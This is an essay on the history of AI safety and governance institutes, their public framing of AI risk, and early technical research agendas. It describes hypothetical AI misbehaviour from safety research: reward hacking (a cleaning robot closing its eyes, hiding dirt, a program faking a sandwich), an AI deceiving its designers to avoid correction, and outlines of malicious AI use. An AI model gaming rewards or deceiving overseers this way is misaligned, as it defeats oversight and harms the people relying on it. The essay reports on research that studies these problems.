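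Bostrom wrote another paper with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Carrick Flynn, a lawyer. They first called it *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* and later renamed it *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They asked which features of superintelligence should change what people want from policy, whatever their politics, but did not propose particular laws.

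One of these features is that the developers of superintelligence would expose everyone in the world to a risk, including people who had no say. The paper gives this as a reason for everyone to get a share of the benefits. Sharing might also become very cheap. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times the size of today's whole economy, so even a fairly selfish government or company could afford to be generous.

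They also considered digital minds, which might deserve moral concern and could copy themselves very quickly. A rule such as one vote per person would not work well if someone could make a million copies of themselves before an election. They wanted decision-makers who could reason about new situations without relying on precedent, because the decisions would be unfamiliar and might have to be made fast. These ideas describe what good policy would achieve, but leave open who would carry it out and why they would want to.

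Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. Sandberg writes that the field then had "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". The plan was Dafoe's research agenda, which came out in 2018. It divided the subject into the likely course of the technology, the politics of those competing to develop it, and the institutions that people should ideally create. The politics included relations between countries. Jeffrey Ding's long FHI report on China's AI capabilities, also published in 2018, challenged several common beliefs about China's competition with the United States. The programme eventually became FHI's largest team.

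FHI had some practical advantages over MIRI in this work. It already employed people from several disciplines, so hiring a political scientist was not unusual. Politicians were also willing to listen to its researchers. Sandberg names eight people from FHI, including Bostrom, Ord and Dafoe, whom the British Parliament invited to speak, though some invitations came later or concerned other risks.

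These advantages probably mattered more than any difference in ideas. Shulman understood the danger of a race as early as anyone at Oxford, and Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky about much of the technical danger.

### Cambridge and talk of a race

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in Cambridge in 2016 with a £10m grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Its partners were Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Price, one of CSER's founders, became its academic director, and Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former British diplomat, ran it.

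The centre studied the effects of both existing AI and much more advanced systems. Its subjects included autonomous weapons and how well people can understand the decisions algorithms make about them. Researchers could join it without accepting that AI might cause human extinction, and CSER could contribute to AI policy while still covering other risks in its own programme.

CSER also tried to reach politicians directly. In 2017 it sent written evidence to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into AI. Such committees accept evidence from anybody, so the submission shows whom CSER wanted to influence but not whether it succeeded.

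In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks* (2018), Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who by then worked at both Cambridge centres, argued that talking about an AI race could itself be dangerous. Such talk was already common. In 2017 China had announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

They identified dangers at three stages:

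1. Even if there is no race, talk of one can make countries feel threatened and make careful public discussion seem like a luxury.
2. If a race does begin, the competitors may neglect safety or come into conflict.
3. If somebody wins, power may end up in very few hands.

Talk of a race could increase enmity, which raises risk in the Oxford model. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI as something all countries could benefit from together.

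Their argument raises a problem for the earlier papers. Shulman and Armstrong had described a race whose winner could end the balance of power, because they wanted governments to see the need for cooperation. A general who read one of these papers might instead decide to start a national AI project at once. But avoiding the subject would make it impossible to negotiate a treaty to prevent a race, and it would do little to restrain governments that have already decided to compete. The practical advice is probably to be careful about claiming that a race exists or that somebody can win it.

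### The report on malicious use

In February 2018, 26 researchers from 14 institutions, including Oxford and Cambridge, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER led the work. Their co-authors included Dafoe and Ó hÉigeartaigh, along with people from OpenAI, a digital rights group and an American defence think tank. Nobody from MIRI took part, but Amodei and Steinhardt, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, were also co-authors.

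"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, with participants from fields such as computer security, drones, AI safety and counterterrorism. It describes scenarios of how criminals, terrorists or governments might misuse AI, and what would make each attack easier or harder. It covers only AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It leaves out accidents, including the loss of control that MIRI worried about, and indirect harms such as mass unemployment.

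They divided the attacks into three areas:

| Area | Example of an attack | Why AI would help the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Digital security | Fraudulent emails written for each victim | It could do the research and writing that now take a person's time |
| Physical security | A swarm of small armed drones | One person could control many machines from far away |
| Political security | Fake videos, or mass surveillance of dissidents | It could produce or analyse far more material than people can |

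The emails illustrate the main argument. Deceiving a particular person takes time, because the fraudster has to find out about their job and friends. Fraudsters therefore have to choose between sending a few convincing messages and a great many crude ones. If an AI does the research, they can send a great many convincing ones. The report predicted that AI would reduce the work needed for existing attacks in this way, make some new attacks possible, and make attacks in general more effective and harder to trace.

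Their four main recommendations were fairly modest:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent misuse.
2. AI researchers should consider how people might misuse their work, and warn those affected when they can foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of such problems, such as computer security.
4. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

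The paper also suggested further research into whether AI researchers should sometimes assess the risks of a result before publishing it, or share a system with only a few people at first. Bostrom had already raised this question about openness, but here it didn't depend on superintelligence.

The workshop method was suitable for identifying possible attacks, but it couldn't establish how likely they were. The participants had been chosen partly because they thought about attacks for a living, and they had few real cases to study. Some of their examples now seem well chosen. Criminals do use AI to write fraudulent messages and imitate people's voices, although this took longer than a year or two to become common.

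The recommendation about publishing had an early test in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. Many researchers complained that the danger was exaggerated, and OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much harm, so the episode is weak evidence about whether withholding a more capable system would work. But it showed that a leading company was willing to try an idea that had recently been discussed at workshops.

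The report had very little in common with the first papers on AI governance. Shulman had asked what countries could do about an intelligence explosion. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors started from systems that people could already use, and gave advice that officials could follow without having an opinion about superintelligence.

### Oxford's programme leaves, and MIRI returns to policy

FHI's governance team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. It became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and so survived when FHI closed three years later. Oxford had been a good place to start the field, but the team evidently no longer needed the university's name enough to accept those restrictions.

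In some of its later work, the team returned to earlier questions. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at FHI proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any enormous profits. It was a practical version of the argument that everyone who bears the risk should share the benefits. Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi studied the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology, to see what people might learn from its failure about controlling AI. Shulman had made the same comparison in 2009.

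MIRI returned to governance after its leaders lost hope in technical research. According to MIRI's own history, it moved much of its effort into public communication in 2023, following the success of ChatGPT, and started a programme on technical AI governance in 2024. Its topics include how countries could check that others are keeping an agreement to limit AI.

The problem looks more manageable now than it did to Shulman and Armstrong. They thought AI research needed little more than skilled people and computers, but developers now train the most capable systems on huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Only a few companies can make those chips. This makes AI more like nuclear weapons than it used to be. Inspectors could lose this advantage, however, if researchers learned to build equally capable systems with far fewer chips.

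MIRI's call for a halt to all AI development goes well beyond anything Oxford or Cambridge proposed before 2018. Shulman and Armstrong thought a ban would require strong evidence. MIRI believes that evidence now exists, but it has yet to convince the governments that would have to agree to a ban.

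## Did the institutes speak of benefit or of catastrophe, and did it matter?

In January 2013, MIRI described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". It now says on its website that human extinction is the default outcome of building AI smarter than people. FLI's language changed in the same direction. In 2015 it asked researchers to support "robust and beneficial" AI, and in 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence.

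The institutes usually spoke of both benefit and catastrophe, which makes the effects of either kind of language hard to trace. Yudkowsky gave his 2008 chapter a balanced title, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", but it also contains his best-known warning, that an AI need not hate people to kill them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

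### MIRI gives up the Singularity

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, agreed to change its name as part of a sale, according to its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). That month it sold the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it had launched with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2006. The buyer was Singularity University, a separate organisation that taught people about new technology.

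The new name dropped the terms "singularity" and "artificial intelligence". "Singularity" had made the old name confusing for years. According to *The Singularity Wars*, an account written soon afterwards for the LessWrong community, Yudkowsky used the word to mean an intelligence explosion, while Kurzweil mostly meant accelerating technological change. Parts of the software industry had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" since interest in AI collapsed in the early 1990s.

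When MIRI (2013) announced its new name, it reported that researchers in its market research had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI therefore considered the new name's vagueness an advantage, and pointed out that university departments also tend to have very general names. It gave no figures, and the sale had forced it to find another name anyway. But the comments suggest that even researchers willing to talk to MIRI worried about how its name would sound to their colleagues.

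### CSER and the Terminator

CSER's full name, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, refers to catastrophe. In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced a centre for "extinction-level" risks, and Price warned of a possible "Pandora's box" moment with AI. He told a news agency that he was worried about machines "that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

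Journalists preferred malicious machines. The BBC illustrated *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* with a picture of the Terminator and explained how the films' computer network turns on its makers. The Next Web reported in *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) that the centre planned "(believe it or not)" to study robots taking over the world "Terminator style". Another headline announced a "Terminator centre".

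A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics collected these headlines and offered an explanation of the harm they did. People dismiss a silly-looking idea without examining it, perhaps because it seems to go against common sense or because they don't want to be associated with it. Silliness also spreads by association, so a picture of a robot with red eyes can discredit an argument that has nothing to do with robots.

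The post considered several remedies. Researchers could use dull language, such as "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then officials and funders would probably ignore them as well. They could play down everything radical, but they might end up trying to silence colleagues who mentioned it. The post's preferred method was to lead people slowly from one sensible claim to the next, though by its own account this might take a lifetime. FLI's conference in Puerto Rico came close to this method by putting the session on the intelligence explosion after those on jobs and human-level AI.

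There is little evidence that the headlines damaged CSER. By the time Whitehead wrote about the centre, 26 scientists, including Hawking, had signed on to support it. Whitehead's article also began with scenarios that could come from a Hollywood film, but then treated the subject seriously. However, eminent people risk little by looking a bit silly. The coverage may have kept away young researchers who were still looking for a permanent job, but nobody counted them.

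### The warnings of 2014

The 2014 newspaper article *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, by Russell, Tegmark, Wilczek and Hawking, was prompted by a Hollywood film and deliberately made use of it. In the film, Johnny Depp's character becomes a superintelligent machine. The four scientists wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

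In "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines" (2014), Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek began with the hope of ending war, disease and poverty, then turned to autonomous weapons, lost jobs and machines that improve their own design. They argued that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it and its long-term effects on whether anyone can control it. They compared humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on.

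The article named all four institutes as rare exceptions to this neglect, and at least two of them shared it. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* said the article highlighted "very plausible risks". The Future of Humanity Institute quoted the sentence that mentioned its own work. Both institutes were evidently happy with talk of catastrophe when it came from people this well known.

Later warnings were shorter and blunter. *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, in The Conversation, quotes Hawking's remark that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" and Musk's 2014 remark that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Neither man was an AI researcher, and critics soon used that against them.

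### A letter about benefits

FLI released its open letter in January 2015, while journalists were still repeating these remarks. The letter called for "robust and beneficial" AI in its title. The text set out the goal of "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" and mentioned "potential pitfalls", but superintelligence was discussed only in a section of the attached research document.

| Date | Text | Hope | Danger |
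|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Cambridge's announcement of CSER | "Shifting some probability from bad outcomes to good ones" | "Extinction-level" risks |
| January 2013 | MIRI's announcement of its new name | Intelligence that "benefits society" | None mentioned |
| 2014 | Article by Hawking and colleagues | "The biggest event in human history" | It "might also be the last" |
| January 2015 | FLI's open letter | "Robust and beneficial" AI | "Potential pitfalls" |

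The headlines were alarming despite the letter's mild wording. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that news outlets had turned a "pretty bloodless" letter into a call to protect humanity from machines. Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters wrote almost entirely about superintelligence. She said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build something beneficial. In May, her *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) still contrasted the media's focus on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates with the opinions of people in the field.

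FLI was partly responsible for this. Days after the letter came out, Musk announced his donation to FLI in a video in which he described scenarios where "recovery of human civilization does not occur". Journalists were far more likely to quote that than the letter's phrase "potential pitfalls". FLI had much less control over what the public heard than over the text that researchers signed.

### The argument for speaking of benefit

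Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, gave a general argument for this approach in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017). He distinguished between extrinsic measures, which put outside pressure on AI researchers through rules or rewards, and intrinsic measures, which make researchers want to build beneficial systems. He thought that most efforts relied on extrinsic measures, and that people had neglected how researchers would react to them.

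Such reactions can decide whether a measure works. Baum pointed out that most dog owners obey laws about cleaning up after their dogs, although the police rarely enforce them. But a ban on burning the American flag might lead to more burned flags, because burning one would become a protest. He recommended choosing messengers whom researchers respect, framing the message so that beneficial AI appeals to them, and building social norms that favour it.

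If Baum was right, beginning by telling researchers that their work may kill everyone could make them defend their field instead of thinking about the problem, and resist later rules more strongly. FLI's letter gave them a flattering role as the people who would make AI go well. However, Baum took his examples from other subjects because there was so little research on AI. They make his argument plausible, but they aren't evidence of how AI researchers behave.

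In *Artificial intelligence* (Sandberg, 2015), FHI's Anders Sandberg explained why he had signed the letter. He thought the worst risks came from very smart future systems with no limits on their goals. But he also thought the letter made sense to people who did not worry about superintelligence, because researchers had put so little effort into controlling complex systems of any kind. Someone who held that view could seek broad support for a mild text without hiding anything.

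Mild language did not protect FLI from attack. In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, who ran a Washington think tank on technology policy, accused the campaign of "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed its aims, and that the goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure that it could continue. The signatures helped FLI because it is difficult to portray the leaders of a field as opposed to it.

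### What a mild text hides

The easier a letter is to sign, the less its signatures show about what the signatories believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 out of 1,000 researchers are seriously worried about superintelligence. A mild letter might attract 95% of the worried researchers and 80% of the others, which makes 845 signatures, but only 34% of the signatories would be worried. A letter that warns of extinction might attract 60% of the worried researchers and 5% of the others, which makes only 215 signatures, but 84% of the signatories would be worried. The mild letter is therefore better for showing that the subject is respectable, but the warning gives better evidence that experts are afraid.

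Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who had spoken alongside Musk and Bostrom in Puerto Rico, shows how wide the disagreement could be. Although he helped with both the letter and the research document, he told Popular Science that an AI takeover was something people could worry about, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned that systems might reach their goals in unanticipated ways, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law. He thought a few people should study runaway AI, much as a few physicists calculate the effects of unlikely cosmic disasters.

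Selman's reason was that some problems become exponentially harder as they grow. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more variable. A machine that improved itself might therefore gain very little from each improvement. This is a serious objection to a rapid intelligence explosion, and the worried signatories disagreed with it, but their disagreement did not appear in the letter.

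The letter certainly misled the journalist who wrote the Popular Science article. Though sympathetic, and having interviewed two of the people involved, the journalist thought FLI felt no particular urgency about superintelligence. After Musk's announcement, the journalist added a note admitting to having underplayed FLI's interest in immediate action.

A text that leaves out extinction also leaves out the main reason for paying attention to an unlikely danger. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Its rough standard was commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights. A one in 10,000 chance of AI destroying humanity would be a thousand times that rate. But readers who know only about "pitfalls" can't apply the principle, because they don't know how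 bad the disaster might be.

Price's principle rules out dismissing the risk, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on it or what to do. He wrote the article in response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He thought the dispute between the two sides was unnecessary because good regulation would have to deal with both kinds of risk.

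### Andrew Ng's objections

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the best-known critic of the catastrophic framing among people building AI. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no path from the software his field was writing to software that would "turn evil". He compared trying to prevent that to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", which he didn't work on either. He thought it might be a terrible problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but that nobody could do anything productive about it yet.

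In March 2016 Ng told a conference that he didn't object to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it", according to Fortune (2016). His criticism was sharper a year later, when the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that hype about evil AI was helping to cover up a more serious issue, job losses.

Ng argued partly against the evil machines of films. Price and Yudkowsky had both explained that a machine would not need to be evil to be dangerous, but Ng was responding to Musk and Hawking, whose brief warnings left that out. The catastrophic framing may have made the argument for AI risk easier to dismiss by spreading it in its crudest form.

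Ng's stronger point was that early work would be useless. Russell and Tegmark thought the hardest questions might take decades to answer, which is a reason to start early even if the danger is far away. Ng's timescale also looks much too long now, though his worry about jobs has held up better. His evidence for the timescale was that translation programs had been trained on more text than any person could read and were still far worse than human translators. Language models trained on even more text now translate very well, and AI has reached the standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade before forecasters expected.

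By then the field had begun to divide. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing systems, and "futurists", who wanted to focus on much more advanced ones. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought stories about superintelligence were important but might distract people from pressing issues.

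### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper's style so that they would differ only in subject.

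All participants then rated AI's possible effects. The table gives the changes Hoes and Gilardi found after people read the existential headlines. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Question | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause existential harm? | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
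| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Can AI cause immediate harm? | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely is immediate harm? | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How great would its impact be? | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none were true, three or four would still likely pass the usual 5% test by chance.

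The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Distraction from immediate harms should have lowered the figures for those harms, but only one fell, by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, and the same effect did not appear in the larger third study. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

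This is good evidence against a large distraction effect on public opinion, at least right after reading. But critics such as Ng also worried about where attention and money go. Newspapers have limited space and foundations limited budgets, so stories about extinction could crowd out other subjects even if readers stayed just as concerned about job losses.

A much smaller study looked at MIRI's current message. Nate Soares spoke about his and Yudkowsky's book at Harvard in March 2026, then responded to questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

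| How much people knew beforehand | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The event persuaded newcomers most, and none of the ten self-described experts became more worried. If AI researchers in 2015 were like those experts, blunt warnings would have done little to worry them. But only two experts changed their answers, and an audience that chose to hear a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is hardly typical. Also, no comparison group heard a milder talk, and Soares was studying the effect of his own speech.

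*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to the right audience, surveying 111 people who had studied or worked in machine learning. Each read one of four randomly assigned texts, which included a passage by Russell and an ordinary news story about AI. With fewer than 30 people per text on average, the experiment could have detected only large differences in their reactions.

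Field's survey gives clearer evidence about mild statements. Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone with both views could have signed FLI's 2015 letter while rejecting the fears behind it.

None of these studies can establish how researchers would have reacted to a blunter letter in 2015, and nobody tried two versions of the letter at the time. Most participants were members of the public, with no career or reputation in AI to protect. All of them answered after ChatGPT had made the subject familiar and many leading scientists had publicly said they were worried.

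### The return to open warning

In March 2023 FLI published a very different letter. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Russell and many others signed it. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports interviews with some of the early signatories about their reasons for signing. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

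Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So by 2023 the word "extinction" no longer prevented a statement from getting broad support in the field. In a poll that July, 70% of American voters also agreed with the statement, according to Kestin and Soares.

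MIRI's book followed in September 2025. A month later FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from leading AI scientists to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. MIRI still goes further and wants to halt all AI development, but the two institutes now sound more alike than they did in 2015.

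One possible explanation is that FLI's early mildness made the subject respectable, so that respectable people could then say more alarming things. The order of events fits this, but AI also improved enormously between 2015 and 2023, and that alone might have persuaded the same people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave prominent warnings about AI in 2023 and attributed his change of mind largely to what the new systems could do.

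The institutes also asked for different things. In 2015 FLI wanted researchers to study safety, which they could agree to for many reasons. A government needs a much stronger reason to ban a technology worth trillions of dollars, and the possibility of extinction is the strongest available. Much of the change in language therefore came from the change in what FLI wanted, so it doesn't show that the earlier wording was a mistake.

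The word "beneficial" did have a drawback, which became clear only later. In their reply to Atkinson, Russell and Tegmark proudly counted the billion dollars promised to the newly founded OpenAI as an investment in beneficial AI research. The label was broad enough to include a company that was going to build the most powerful systems it could. Just over seven years later, FLI asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest model.

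## How did the differences shape research agendas before 2018?

FLI's January 2015 open letter came with a list of problems that AI researchers could start on. MIRI had released its own list ten days before FLI's Puerto Rico conference. Two more followed in 2016, one by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, and the other by MIRI. Several problems appear on more than one list, so comparing the lists shows how the institutes' ideas changed as the intended readers shifted from people who liked mathematical logic to people who trained neural networks.

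### Six topics from MIRI

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the first list on 23 December. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes. They proposed six topics:

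- **Realistic world models:** how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
- **Decision theory:** how it should work out what would happen if it acted differently.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how it should treat conclusions that it hasn't had time to work out.
- **Vingean reflection:** how it can trust an agent more intelligent than itself, whose actions it can't predict. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge.
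- **Error tolerance:** how to build an agent that lets people correct it.
- **Value learning:** how it can learn what people want.

The first four topics account for eight of the fourteen technical problems that Soares and Fallenstein stated. One of these eight concerns an agent whose goal is to make diamond, which is about as simple as a goal can be, since diamond is a particular arrangement of atoms. But the agent's model of the world may be a program in which nothing is labeled "atom". If the agent learns quantum physics, its programmers' idea of an atom may not match anything in its model. The problem is to work out how the agent should find its goal in such a model.

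Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain why they wanted theory to come before practice. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by searching the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search that tree, but programmers need the idea of it to understand what their shortcuts approximate. MIRI wanted a similar idealized method for intelligence in general.

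Soares and Fallenstein expected early superhuman systems to do much of the later safety research, so they looked for problems that people couldn't safely hand over. Corrigibility is the clearest example, because people couldn't safely rely on an AI that has a reason to deceive them to design one that doesn't. They also wanted problems that few others were working on, so they left out program verification (using proofs to check software), which they considered crucial but which many researchers already studied.

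MIRI's technical research agenda discussed a superintelligent agent in the abstract and mentioned neither neural networks nor deep learning. It cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* throughout, along with MIRI's own reports, logicians such as Kurt Gödel, and philosophers such as David Lewis. According to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI wrote the agenda mainly for a technical audience that included AI scientists. But a scientist who trained neural networks would have found little in it to try on a computer.

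In the LessWrong comments on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader doubted that anybody could develop a useful theory of safety before the technology existed, and said that even a primitive prototype had been immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein had already argued that, although all early work might turn out to be irrelevant, starting early was wiser than trying to produce the whole theory at the last minute. Their argument is a good reason to start early, but a weaker reason to start with decision theory.

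### The same topics in a longer list

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote the document attached to FLI's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, for a much wider audience. They included questions for economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists, such as which jobs AI would take over first, whether governments could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, and who should be liable for self-driving cars. They noted that carmakers might face 20,000 lawsuits even if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year.

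For computer scientists, they divided the subject into four parts:

| Part | The question | Near-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a self-driving car's software obeys its specification |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Finding out whether the specification was a good one |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Detecting intruders |
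| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Handing control of a car back to its driver |

Verification and validity are easy to confuse. A proof about an AI shows that if the world meets certain assumptions, the system will meet certain requirements. The proof can be correct but unhelpful, because the assumptions are false or the requirements are bad. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might be required to pick up as much dirt as possible. It can do this by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again and again, so proving that it will meet its requirement would show that it will misbehave.

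The second half of the document covers the same four parts for systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. It includes all six of MIRI's topics, with Vingean reflection under verification, corrigibility under control, and the other four under validity. Russell and his co-authors cited at least six of MIRI's technical reports, as well as work by Bostrom and Omohundro.

But Russell and his co-authors gave MIRI's topics a different place in their argument. They discussed corrigibility after several pages on employment, privacy and cars, under a heading that already covered a familiar engineering problem. The first half of the paper covered systems that companies already sold or were developing. The AI in the second half was more speculative, but they asked readers to accept only that its chance of arriving was not negligible. They compared the research to home insurance, which people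 buy without expecting a fire. They also quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers who had expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of these agendas, points out that MIRI's topics did not directly address an AI that serves several people or groups with different interests. The legal and ethical questions in the 2015 document's longer list began to address this problem.

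### Two lists for machine learning

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote for people who built machine learning systems. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could lead to speculation that lacked precision. They imagined a robot that cleans an office, and described five ways in which it could go wrong:

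1. **Negative side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
2. **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
3. **Scalable oversight:** people can't check its work often enough, so it throws away a phone along with the sweet wrappers.
4. **Safe exploration:** it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
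5. **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in an office and uses the same methods in a factory, where they are dangerous.

The section on side effects shows how they worked. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything it might break. Penalising every change to the room doesn't work either, because the robot would stop people from changing anything. A better method is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example if the robot is holding a heavy box.

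They also considered penalising the robot for having influence, using a measure called empowerment, which reflects how precisely an agent can control what happens next. An agent that can either press a button or leave it alone has one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million homes, so the measure doesn't capture how much harm the agent could do. Amodei and his co-authors left the problem open but suggested a first experiment. Researchers could give a program a block to move through a room full of vases, rearrange the vases each time, and see whether the program learned to avoid them without being told to.

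"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated reward hacking as a general problem rather than a series of mistakes by careless designers. One of the six causes it listed was Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. For example, a designer might notice that good cleaners use a lot of bleach and reward a cleaning robot for using it. The robot could then pour bleach down the drain.

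For oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested that people inspect a small share of a cleaning robot's work in detail while the robot learns to predict their approval from signs that are easier to observe. It might learn that a clean-looking floor usually means a satisfied user. Hiding dirt under a rug would make that sign unreliable, so a robot that needed reliable signs would have a reason not to do it.

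Later in 2016, MIRI published its second list, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). It assumed that future AI would resemble current machine learning but be far more capable. It was written for machine learning researchers and cited much more of their work than Soares and Fallenstein had, though it still relied on Bostrom and Omohundro for the reasons to worry. Four of its eight topics each closely resemble one of the five in *Concrete Problems*.

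| MIRI's topic | An example | Nearest concrete problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A program seems to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but has only learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones | Distributional shift |
| Robust human imitation | A program gives answers that have human grammar but make no sense | None |
| Informed oversight | A program copies a novel, and its supervisor can't tell | Scalable oversight |
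| Generalizable environmental goals | A program that should serve a sandwich shows the camera a picture of one and puts a rock on the scale | Reward hacking |
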